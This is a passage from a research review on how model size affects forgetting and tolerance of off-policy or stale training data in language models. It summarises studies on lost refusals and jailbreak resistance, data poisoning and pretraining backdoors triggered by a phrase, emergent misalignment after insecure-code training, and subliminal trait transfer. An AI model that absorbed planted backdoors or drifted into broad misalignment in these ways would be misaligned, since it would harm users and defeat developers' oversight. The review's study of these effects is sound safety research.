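Thede and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent effect of size. They used the same settings to train seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters. They tested knowledge, reasoning and behaviour such as refusing unsafe requests, hedging and keeping to a required format. Supervised instruction tuning did the most damage. DPO did less damage and sometimes restored lost abilities, although it also used a fixed dataset.

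Part of the disagreement may come from how long each model was pretrained. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained small language models to vary size and training length separately. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. But a model with 6 million parameters forgot more the longer it was pretrained, because it had less spare capacity for new information. Developers often train small models on far more text per parameter than large ones, so a comparison of released models mixes the effects of size and training length.

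Marek and colleagues also found a remedy for forgetting that worked better than using a larger model. They had the starting model generate text, then penalized changes in its predictions on that text during fine-tuning. This almost eliminated forgetting unless the model was close to its capacity.

### Is the data or the learning rate to blame?

A month after *RL's Razor*, a second group, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), reported in *Retaining by Doing* that on-policy data reduces forgetting. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers written either by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model or by the model itself before training.

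The tests of forgetting included the safety benchmarks WildGuardTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, which measures whether it resists prompts designed to get around its safety training. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than GRPO across the model families and sizes. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference, so the penalty doesn't explain GRPO's advantage.

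Supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own answers still caused forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced the forgetting. This resembles Lanchantin and colleagues' result for DPO, where somewhat stale samples worked about as well as fresh ones.

In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach replied in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that most of this forgetting comes from poorly chosen settings. They repeated some of Chen and colleagues' experiments with the original supervised settings, then with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. The table shows changes in points, averaged over three seeds. "Other tasks" is the average of five tests, including the two safety benchmarks.

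| Model and new task | Original settings, new task | Original settings, other tasks | Lower rate, new task | Lower rate, other tasks | GRPO, new task | GRPO, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 | −24.0 | +6.2 | −2.7 | +8.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 | −33.0 | +12.1 | +0.6 | +12.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | +26.3 | −20.8 | +24.6 | −3.9 | +21.6 | −0.3 |
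| Llama 8B, instruction following | +22.6 | −25.9 | +18.2 | −1.6 | +21.4 | −2.0 |

Lowering the learning rate and batch size removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. For general knowledge, it also improved the score on the new task.

The table also contains a size comparison that Joshi and colleagues don't discuss, in which the learning rate determines which model looks more tolerant of off-policy data. With the original settings, the larger model lost more points on the other tasks than the smaller one, even though its learning rate was half as high, but with the lower rate it lost fewer. The GRPO results help isolate the effect of off-policy training. At the original settings, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 24 to 32 points more with supervised fine-tuning than with GRPO, and the 1-billion-parameter model lost 21 to 24 points more. At the lower rate, the larger model did slightly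 better with supervised fine-tuning than with GRPO, while the smaller one still lost 3 to 4 points more.

This comparison covers only two models, from different Llama releases. The larger model also started with higher scores. At the original settings, both models lost similar percentages of their starting scores (59% and 44% for the larger model, 55% and 45% for the smaller one).

The reply is harder to reconcile with the size sweep in *RL's Razor*. Both studies trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters on the same chemistry questions, and Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a range of learning rates. Yet Joshi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gained 34.6 points in chemistry and lost an average of only 1.4 points on nine measures of older abilities. Their 14-billion-parameter model gained 26.5 points and lost 1.3.

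The two studies may have measured different parts of the same trade-off between new skill and older abilities. The 7-billion-parameter model gained most of its chemistry skill with little loss of older abilities. When Joshi and colleagues chose its settings by chemistry score alone, it gained another 2.2 points in chemistry but lost another 7.1 on its older abilities.

### Safety scores at 7 and 14 billion parameters

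Joshi and colleagues ran the 14-billion-parameter experiments to check whether their conclusions hold at a larger size. They again found that poor settings caused severe forgetting and better ones mostly avoided it. But their average combines seven measures of ability with two of safety, so the next table shows the safety scores separately. It gives the changes, again in points, for supervised fine-tuning at the settings with the best combined score for new and old tasks.

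| New task | All nine measures, 7B | All nine measures, 14B | WildGuardTest, 7B | WildGuardTest, 14B | WildJailbreak, 7B | WildJailbreak, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | −1.4 | −1.3 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −3.6 | −7.9 |
| Tool use | −2.8 | −1.6 | −3.5 | −1.7 | −3.9 | −6.2 |
| Bar exam questions | −9.9 | −5.3 | −12.0 | −6.4 | −10.9 | −17.7 |

The larger model lost less on average and on refusing harmful requests, but more on resisting jailbreaks. It had more to lose because it started at 32.8% on WildJailbreak, compared with 21.5% for the smaller model. But it also lost a larger percentage of its starting score on all three tasks, though the difference was small for tool use and bar exam questions. After training, it still resisted more jailbreaks than the smaller model.

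Step size is unlikely to explain these results, because the two models had the same learning rate and batch size for chemistry and tool use. Random variation in the prompts is also unlikely to explain them, since the WildJailbreak test has nearly 2,000 prompts. But the results come from a single pair of models, and the larger model did worse on one safety measure, which an average would have hidden.

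On-policy training didn't reliably preserve resistance to jailbreaks either. Joshi and colleagues also tested on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that has seen a correct answer. After self-distillation on chemistry, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 8.1 points on WildJailbreak and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 13.8. Both losses were larger than with supervised fine-tuning. Self-distillation also did worse at both sizes on tool use, though it did slightly better on bar exam questions.

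### Do larger models absorb harmful data more readily?

Harmful text is usually off-policy for a model with safety training, because the model would rarely write it. If larger models learn better from text they wouldn't write themselves, they may also learn harmful behaviour more easily.

Early experiments on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data, gave mixed results. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. One attack was meant to make the models misjudge the sentiment of certain texts. The 3-billion-parameter model misjudged more than twice as many as the smallest model. Its error rate was close to 100%, so the largest model had little room to do worse. A second attack, meant to reduce performance on many tasks, affected the largest model less. *Foundational Challenges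 in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study that found no substantial difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters when the poisoned data entered during RLHF.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. One dataset trained models to answer harmful requests, another to show political bias, and a third to write insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year. The researchers measured how much each model's score for the unwanted behaviour rose during training.

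Larger models learned to answer harmful requests and show political bias significantly more readily. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for harmful answers rose by an extra 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If this is the natural logarithm, the score would rise by about 0.15 more in a model ten times as large. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

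Gemma 2 showed the opposite pattern for harmful answers and political bias, with the larger versions learning less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may have made the larger versions more robust, or that the smallest version was unusually vulnerable.

The results for harmful answers may overstate the effect of size on learning. The score depends partly on how specific and convincing the answers are, so a more capable model could score higher than a less capable one even if training had weakened both models' refusals equally. Bowen and colleagues offer two other explanations. Larger models may learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to undo. To help tell these two apart, they propose comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviour.

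The number of harmful documents needed to plant a backdoor during pretraining hardly changes with model size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using three seeds for each setup. They added documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. Larger models trained on more clean text, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

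Size therefore gave no protection in these experiments, although the test could have missed a moderate effect. The number of documents needed could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 at each size, so one model might need more than twice as many as another. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than overcoming safety training, which these models did not have.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

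Training on a narrow harmful task can also affect behaviour in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied it in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Comparing the two copies' scores separates the effect of the insecure code from any damage caused by fine-tuning itself.

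Only two open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned under both random seeds. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. The effect was largest in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, at 3.7 points, and close to zero in the smallest models.

This trend depends heavily on a few very large models. Two of the 13 models are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and GPT-4o's size is an estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters in mixture-of-experts models, and counting only those used for each token would change how the models rank by size. The trend may reverse below about 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters in which larger ones were less misaligned, although that result wasn't statistically significant.

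The trend may also reflect learning rates, since Schreiber and Goldstein set a different rate for each model. In a separate run with GPT-4o, they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task.

When the training data was reckless medical advice, the correlation between size and misalignment rose to 0.90, and all 12 models tested became misaligned. This correlation may partly reflect larger models learning the task better, because giving dangerous advice is close to what the alignment test measures. But larger models also lost more truthfulness on a separate test, with a correlation of 0.72.

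Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better initial alignment scores tended to lose more, even after they controlled for size. Similarly, in the WildJailbreak results, the model with more resistance lost more of it.

In five of the seven insecure-code runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task while its alignment was still intact. Stopping at that point would have avoided the misalignment. Stopping early may not prevent ordinary forgetting, however, because older abilities began to decline early in training in Joshi and colleagues' runs with high learning rates.

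### Traits passed through another model's text

Training text that contains nothing harmful can still change a model's behaviour. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher by training on text that has no apparent connection to it. In one example from *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher instructed to prefer emerald writes sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name emerald as its favourite colour, and related traits can become more likely too. Filtering the text for harmful content wouldn't catch this transfer.

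No published study appears to have tested whether larger students are more or less susceptible to subliminal learning. The closest evidence comes from *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which reports an experiment with 102 teachers that preferred dogs, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The strength of the teacher's preference explained 74% of the variation in the students' transfer rankings. If larger teachers developed stronger preferences, their students would pick up more of the trait even if student size had no effect. A fair test would therefore need teachers with equally strong preferences at every size.

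### Which safety outcomes have researchers compared across sizes?

Researchers have compared refusals, jailbreak resistance, truthfulness, political bias and emergent misalignment across model sizes, mostly after training on fixed datasets. They have also compared overoptimization, which was less severe in the larger Pythia models. But most of these studies didn't train the same models on-policy, so they don't show how much of the damage came from the mismatch between the data and the policy.

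Several experiments compared fresh and stale samples at more than one model size, but they scored only summaries or mathematics. None of them tested whether the models still refused harmful requests, resisted jailbreaks or answered truthfully. So there is no direct evidence on whether larger models keep their safety behaviour better when reinforcement learning uses stale samples.

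## What could explain the tolerance of larger models?

Any explanation has to account for mixed results. The larger Pythia policies coped better with stale summaries, but in two of three reasoning studies Qwen3-8B lost more than twice as many points as Qwen3-1.7B. There are six possible explanations. Larger models may need smaller changes, shift their probabilities less with each update, or rely less on shallow features of the text. Developers may train them in smaller steps. Larger models may also learn faster or have less left to gain, or they may resist change. Several of these could be true at once, and some would make a large model look tolerant even if stale samples harmed it as much as they harm a small one.

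### Do larger models need smaller changes?

Stale samples do harm because the policy moves away from the version that generated them. A larger model may start closer to a good policy, in which case its policy has to move less during training and old samples stay nearly on-policy for longer. If so, a larger model should move less than a smaller one to achieve the same gain on fresh data, and it should have no advantage on stale data over a smaller model whose policy has moved equally far.

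Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, studied how many better models lie close to a pretrained one. They added random noise to the weights and measured how often the score on a task improved. Their "solution density" is the probability of improving by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \mathbb{P}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\,s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,\big]$$

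Here $\theta$ is the pretrained weights, $s$ is the score, and $\epsilon$ is the noise, with a typical size of $\sigma = 0.001$ per weight. If 30 out of 1,000 noisy copies gain at least five points, the density for a five-point margin is 3%.

In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, density rose steadily with size. Noise mostly harmed the smallest models, whereas many noisy copies of the larger ones performed better than the original. Gan and Isola turned this into a training method for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, by testing 3,000 noisy copies of a model, keeping the best 50 and having them vote on each answer. The method did not help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters and barely helped a Qwen model with 0.5 billion. The benefit grew quickly from about 1.5 billion parameters, then shrank as the original models' scores got closer to those from voting.

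The method uses no gradients, and Gan and Isola did not test stale data, so the link to tolerance is indirect. A gradient from stale samples points partly in the wrong direction, but it is more likely to improve the model when many directions would. Gan and Isola suggest a similar reason why training on random or incorrect rewards sometimes improves a model.

That argument has gaps. Density measures how many good models lie within a certain range, but it doesn't show how far ordinary training would move the weights or how much the model's outputs would change. The same noise per weight also moves a larger model farther in total, so a model with 64 times as many weights moves eight times as far.

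The improvements were also specialized. Gan and Isola tested 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and chemistry. The larger the model, the less well a copy's rank on one task predicted its rank on another. A stale update might therefore help a large model with mathematics while making it worse at other tasks.

Noukhovitch and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence from actual training. In one experiment, their Pythia policies generated four summaries of each post instead of two, and trained on the best and worst. The policies learned faster but had drifted further from their starting points by the time they reached a given win rate. The extra drift shrank as the policy grew from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but was still visible at the largest size. These runs had a lag of only one update, so they don't show that less drift protects larger policies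 from very stale samples.

A second line of research asks whether fine-tuning changes a model in a nearly linear way. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model $f_\theta$ with the approximation

$$\bar f_{\theta}(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + \langle \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x),\, \theta-\theta_0\rangle$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights. The gradient in this formula never changes, so each example pushes the weights along the same line throughout training. If a language model's log-probabilities behaved this way, the direction associated with an old response would stay valid, and only its proper weight in the update would go out of date. The order of the data would then matter less, which would fit the smaller effect of shuffling that Tang and colleagues saw in larger policies.

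However, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues don't show that larger models are naturally more linear. They make fine-tuning more linear by adding a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, for moving the weights. With a squared-error loss, they prove that the distance moved by time $t$ is at most

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\| \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\|f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\|\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

$\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ limits how fast the outputs can change as the weights move, and $\|f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\|$ is the model's error before training. Without the penalty, the final fraction becomes $t$, which grows without limit, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the fraction never exceeds 10.

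The bound does suggest one way size could help. A model that starts with half the error can move only half as far if $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the same. But $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ could rise with size and cancel the benefit. A very strong penalty can also keep the model from learning the task. The theory covers supervised training on fixed targets, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did not test stale data. Even if log-probabilities changed almost linearly, the changes would add up over a long response and could produce an extreme importance ratio.

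Size could also matter under Song and colleagues' theory of collapse. In their simplified model, a run fails once the weights have drifted a certain distance, and the speed of the drift is proportional to $\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the share of weights that drift together. If a task involved a quarter as large a share of a bigger model's weights, the drift would be half as fast and an unstable run would last twice as long. Collapse times alone can't test this idea, because they depend on both the speed and the distance. The two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, lasted about equally long, so any such effect was small between those sizes.

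To test whether larger models tolerate stale data because their policies move less during training, researchers could first train each model on fresh data and record how far its policy moves for a given gain in performance. They could then choose stale samples by their KL divergence from the current policy instead of by their lag. If larger models still lost less performance, smaller movement would not be the reason.

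### A smaller shift in probabilities

Even if two models' weights move equally far, their probabilities may change by different amounts. Larger models are often more certain of the next token, and a token with a probability close to 1 can't become much more likely. Suppose an update raises a token's log-odds by 0.5. A probability of 0.60 rises to 0.71, which gives an importance ratio of 1.19, while a probability of 0.95 rises to 0.97, which gives a ratio of only 1.02.

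Larger models could have an advantage on offline data and other models' text before training starts, because they usually predict all kinds of text better and so give these samples more probability. Stale samples came from the model itself, so any advantage there would depend on how quickly the samples' probability changes as the model trains. If this explanation is right, larger models should have ratios closer to 1 at the same lag, a larger effective sample size and fewer clipped tokens.

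The larger Pythia policies were slightly more certain. Noukhovitch and colleagues list each policy's perplexity before reinforcement learning, apparently measured on its own summaries. It was 1.075 at 410 million parameters, 1.071 at 1 billion and 1.068 at 2.8 billion, where 1 would mean complete certainty. By average log-probability, the largest policy was about 9% less uncertain than the smallest. That difference seems too small to explain a large gain in tolerance, though it may have changed during training.

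Few studies directly measure how far probabilities shift, and most cover a single model size. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* reports that between 80% and 95% of tokens still counted as on-policy over the first 400 updates when Qwen3-8B-Base trained on stale samples, whether each batch was used for 4, 8 or 16 updates. Staleness still lowered accuracy, and whole responses can match poorly even when most tokens are acceptable. If each token independently had a 95% chance of acceptance, only 0.6% of 100-token passages would have no rejected tokens.

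*RLAX* reports a different measure for QwQ-32B, the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the trainer and the behaviour policy assign to a token. This difference was below 0.044 in 95% of 512 training steps, equivalent to a probability ratio of about 1.045. Correcting numerical differences between the two programs lowered the threshold to 0.020. Because software alone can change the figure this much, comparing it with one from a smaller model on another system would reveal little about the effect of model size.

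The few comparisons across sizes don't favour larger models. In Zheng, Zhao and Chen's experiments, training on stale samples clipped a larger share of tokens at 32 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion, although the models came from different families. Li, Zhou and Lan found that each update moved their 1.7-billion-parameter model further than their 0.6-billion-parameter model, but they used an unusual optimizer.

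*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) comes closer to a useful measurement. It compares Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart during pretraining, at every model size. The KL divergence between checkpoints mostly exceeded 10 bits per byte of text early in training, while the learning rate was still rising, and was much smaller later. At the end of pretraining, two Pythia models of different sizes differed more than one model did from its own version 1,000 steps earlier. Another model's text may therefore be further off-policy than fairly old text from the model itself, even when both models belong to the same family. The specific numbers don't apply to reinforcement learning, which differs too much from pretraining.

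Small policies may also have trouble because their text differs from the reward model's training data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes training policies of several sizes with a 52-billion-parameter preference model. The smaller policies were generally harder to keep stable. The paper suggests that the preference model judged their responses poorly because 52-billion-parameter models had written all its training data. This mismatch doesn't depend on the age of the samples, but it could make small policies look fragile in an experiment on staleness. Running the same experiment with fresh samples at each size would show whether small policies have trouble even without staleness.

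Researchers could measure the shift in probabilities without training on stale data by saving versions of each model during an on-policy run and calculating importance ratios between versions 1, 4, 16 and 64 updates apart. They would then train each model at whatever lag gives all the models the same effective sample size. If larger models still kept more of their gain, a smaller shift could not be the explanation.

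### Less reliance on length and format

A policy can learn different things from the same rewards. Suppose that, at the start of training, longer summaries usually score higher because short ones leave out important facts. The policy could learn to include the facts or simply to write more. Once all its summaries are long enough, extra length no longer helps. Fresh samples would reflect this, but in stale samples longer summaries would still score higher. A policy that had learned simply to write more would keep making its summaries longer, while one that had learned to include the facts would be affected less.

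If small models rely more on such rules, their losses on stale data should come with visible changes in length or style, and should shrink when the better and worse responses in each pair have the same length and format. The offline Pythia results of Rafailov and colleagues fit the first part of this prediction, because length explained more of what the smallest model had learned. Without online runs, however, these results can't show whether fresher samples would have helped.

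Reasoning tasks also have shallow features, such as answer format. Gan and Isola examined what Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained from their noise-and-vote method on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. For 19.0% of the problems, the original model had the right answer but in a format that the checker rejected. For another 12.3%, the method corrected a wrong answer. Fixing the format therefore accounted for about 60% of the newly correct answers. A large part of GRPO's improvement on the same test also came from fixing the format.

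This breakdown covers one model size, so it can't show that larger models depend less on format, but it raises the possibility that they tolerate stale samples less well. Unlike the best length for a summary, the correct format for an answer stays the same throughout training, so a model can learn it just as well from an old sample. A small model that gains mostly from better formatting might therefore lose little when samples are stale, while a larger model that already uses the right format has only the reasoning left to learn and might lose more. This could partly explain why Qwen3-1.7B lost fewer points than Qwen3-8B in two studies, but neither study separated format from reasoning in its scores.

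A direct test would use two sets of stale samples, one ordinary and one in which good and bad responses match in length and format. If matching helped the small model much more than the large one, shallow features would explain at least part of the difference in tolerance. For math problems, researchers should also score the answer and its format separately.

### Smaller steps

Larger models may look tolerant because developers often train them at lower learning rates. If so, a small model would benefit just as much from the same low rate.

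Song and colleagues' stability boundary makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. If the product of synchronization interval and learning rate can't exceed about $3\times10^{-6}$, the longest stable interval is

$$S_{\max} \approx \frac{3\times10^{-6}}{\eta}$$

The model tolerates an interval of about 3 updates at a learning rate $\eta$ of $10^{-6}$ and about 30 at $10^{-7}$, regardless of its size. If a developer used the higher rate for a 1-billion-parameter model and the lower one for a 70-billion-parameter model, the larger model would be ten times as tolerant, and swapping the rates would reverse the result.

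The shorter interval is an extrapolation, because Song and colleagues tested only intervals of 8, 16 and 32. Their theory also uses the average lag, $(S-1)/2$, instead of the interval. An interval of 30 has an average lag of 14.5, so at ten times the learning rate the equivalent average lag is 1.45, or an interval of about 4 instead of 3. This correction hardly changes the comparison, and the threshold varies by more than that between training setups.

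Experiments that change the learning rate for a single model, such as those by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, strongly support this explanation. But it can't explain all the differences between model sizes, because *GAC* and apparently the Pythia sweep used the same learning rate for every model. It applies better to comparisons between separate projects, where a large production run may have used a much lower rate than a small experiment.

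Even at the same learning rate, two models can move different distances. If $n$ steps all have length $\ell$ and the average cosine between pairs of steps is $c$, the total distance is

$$\ell\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\,c}$$

A cosine of 0 means two steps are at right angles, and a cosine of 1 means they point the same way. After 16 steps, the model is 4 step lengths from where it started if $c = 0$, 5.3 if $c = 0.05$ and 9.4 if $c = 0.3$. Samples therefore go out of date faster when the steps point in similar directions.

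*GAC* reports the cosine similarity between successive gradients in on-policy training. After the first 50 updates, it was within 0.05 of zero in 91% of updates for Qwen3-1.7B, 99% for Qwen3-4B, 98% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for Llama-3.2-3B. The two larger Qwen models may have drifted less because their successive gradients were more often close to orthogonal, although this didn't become more frequent between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The comparison is also imperfect because the optimizer rescales gradients before it changes the weights. With samples 16 updates old, the gradients became much more aligned in all four models, including the larger ones.

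One could separate the effects of model size and step length by training at least two model sizes at several learning rates and lags, with closely spaced settings near the point of collapse. If the models became unstable at the same product of lag and learning rate, size itself would not protect against instability.

### Faster learning and little headroom

A fixed training budget can make a fast learner look tolerant of stale data. Suppose stale data halves the speed of learning but does no lasting harm. A model that learns quickly will still come close to its best score before training stops, while a slow learner won't.

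To see how large the effect can be, suppose a model achieves a share $1-e^{-t/\tau}$ of its possible gain after $t$ updates, so a lower $\tau$ means faster learning. In this invented example, $\tau$ on fresh data is 100 updates for the small model and 50 for the large one, and stale data doubles both.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gain, fresh data, 256 updates | 92% | 99% |
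| Share of possible gain, stale data, 256 updates | 72% | 92% |
| Stale gain as a share of fresh gain, 256 updates | 78% | 93% |
| Stale gain as a share of fresh gain, 1,024 updates | 99% | 100% |

Staleness slows both models by the same factor, but the large model appears much more tolerant after 256 updates. After 1,024 updates, the difference has almost disappeared. If larger models appear more tolerant because they learn faster, the difference should shrink with longer training.

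Limited headroom has a similar effect, because a model that can't gain much from fresh data loses little without it. Gan and Isola saw this in a small network that predicted simple curves. When pretrained only on straight lines, the network predicted them almost perfectly, and random changes could not improve it further.

Both effects could have contributed to the original Pythia result, since the runs were short and staleness mainly slowed PPO down. Extra updates on each batch raised the win rate for a given number of samples at the two smaller sizes, but Noukhovitch and colleagues report no such gain at 2.8 billion parameters. One would expect this if the largest policy was already learning fast enough to approach its best score. The evidence is incomplete because the size sweep used online DPO, and nobody has shown that staleness only slows that method down.

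*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also separates speed from final performance. It compares two ways of running generation and training in parallel. In one, an old version of the policy generates a whole batch before the trainer uses it. In the other, called PipelineRL, the generators receive new weights after every update and use them to continue unfinished responses. Curves fitted to the results had similar ceilings, but PipelineRL approached its ceiling with much less compute. A comparison of short runs would have overstated the long-run difference between the two methods. PipelineRL worked best with a maximum lag of 8 updates.

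Slower learning can't explain all the damage from stale data. All six models that Zheng, Zhao and Chen trained on stale samples with ordinary GRPO still did worse than with fresh samples after about 4,000 updates. Slower learning also doesn't explain the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B in the *GAC* experiments, because its scores did not recover.

A good test would use tasks on which both models start at the same score and reach the same final score with fresh data. Each run would continue until the score levelled off or collapsed. If the large model only reached the same level sooner on stale data, its advantage would be speed. If it settled at a higher level, or did not collapse when the small model did, its greater tolerance would be lasting.

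### Resistance to change

Larger models may tolerate off-policy data because they respond less to training in general. If so, they should gain less from fresh samples as well as lose less from stale ones, and the share of the gain they keep when the samples are stale need not rise. They should also forget less, since forgetting tends to grow with KL divergence from the starting model.

Earlier work suggested that pretraining can make a model harder to change. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) compared models that learned Python code from scratch with models that first learned ordinary text and then Python. Pretraining helped greatly when there was little code to train on, but with plenty of code, some pretrained models ended up worse than those trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", because pretraining seemed to have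 left the weights in a state that adapted poorly.

Hernandez and colleagues found the effect in small models, where it was visible at 1 million parameters with more than 100 million characters of Python. The small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much code as a model of their size would normally need to approach its best performance. The researchers didn't investigate whether better training settings would have fixed the problem, and they warned that large models might behave differently.

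Where code was scarce, their results point the other way. They expressed the benefit of pretraining as the amount of extra Python that a model starting from scratch would have needed to do equally well:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,0.18}\,N^{\,0.38}$$

$D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of parameters and $k$ is a constant. A model ten times as large gets about 2.4 times as much benefit from its pretraining. The larger models therefore adapted better to the new data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they generally resist change.

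More recent results also count against the idea that larger models resist learning from the data. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models usually picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily. Luo and colleagues found that larger students in distillation experiments recovered sooner from an initial drop and then improved further. Rafailov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models moved less during offline preference training but reached higher win rates, so their smaller movement looks more like efficient learning than a failure to learn.

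Researchers could check whether a model resists change by training it on fresh samples, once with the correct rewards and once with the rewards reversed. A model that resists change would improve slowly in the first test and get worse slowly in the second. A model that specifically tolerates stale samples would respond normally in both.

### Which explanations fit the results?

Faster learning and limited headroom are the simplest explanation for the Pythia sweep. They require no special property of large models, and the runs were short. In comparisons between separate projects, differences in learning rate are an obvious possible explanation. Neither explanation accounts well for the lasting losses in reasoning experiments that used one learning rate for every size. Smaller changes remain a plausible explanation there, but the main evidence for them comes from experiments without stale data,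 and the larger Qwen models didn't consistently lose less.

One experiment could distinguish most of the explanations. It would use two model sizes from one family, two learning rates, three lags (including zero) and three seeds, for a total of 36 runs. Researchers would continue each run until it levelled off or collapsed, and record its starting score, response length, distance from the starting model and effective sample size. Only the tests of resistance and shallow features would need additional data.

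| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | Larger models move less for the same gain | Solution density rises from 0.5B to 32B, but without stale data | Match samples by KL divergence instead of lag |
| Smaller shift in probabilities | Importance ratios stay closer to 1 at the same lag | Few measurements, and no clear advantage for larger models | Choose lags that give equal effective sample sizes |
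| Less reliance on shallow features | Small models' losses come with changes in length or format | Fits offline Pythia runs from 1B to 6.9B | Match stale samples on length and format |
| Smaller steps | The size effect disappears at equal learning rates | Strong within one model, but can't explain sweeps with a fixed rate | Vary size and learning rate separately |
| Faster learning or little headroom | The size effect shrinks with longer training | Fits the Pythia sweep, but not collapse or lasting losses | Train to a plateau on tasks with equal room to improve |
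| Resistance to change | Larger models also learn less from fresh data | Mostly contrary, and ossification appeared in small models | Reverse the rewards on fresh samples |

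## Can alignment recipes tuned on small models be trusted on large ones?

None of the explanations for tolerance is well enough established to predict how a much larger model will respond to off-policy data. Developers who can't afford many full-size runs still have to choose a recipe, meaning a training method and its learning rate, lag, data and other settings, and they usually base the choice on tests on small models.

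A test on a small model can reject a recipe that would have worked on the large one, or approve a recipe that fails there. False rejections become more likely if tolerance for off-policy data grows with model size. For example, a 1-billion-parameter model might collapse at a lag that a 70-billion-parameter model would tolerate, and the developer would then generate fresher samples than the large run needs.

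False approvals become more likely when the large run differs from the small one in more than size, for example by using a mixture of experts, a different learning rate or tasks with longer responses. They would also become more likely if tolerance for off-policy data fell with size, as it seemed to in two of the three Qwen3 comparisons.

If a small test wrongly rejects a recipe, developers waste computing power or lose performance on the large model, often without noticing, because nobody runs the rejected recipe at full size. Wrongly approving a recipe can ruin the large run or leave the model with damage that the small test never measured.

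### An early warning from 2022

Anthropic researchers cautioned in a footnote to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022) that alignment work on smaller models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models".

The footnote is about RLHF's effect on general abilities, not about off-policy data. The researchers trained models of several sizes to be helpful and harmless, then tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense. When the prompts contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the small models' average scores but raised those of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. On a test of truthfulness, the benefit of RLHF grew with model size.

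A team that tested only small models would have concluded that RLHF makes a model less capable, and might have rejected it. This shows that an effect can reverse with model size, but it is not evidence that the effect of stale samples also reverses.

### Smaller gains make losses look smaller

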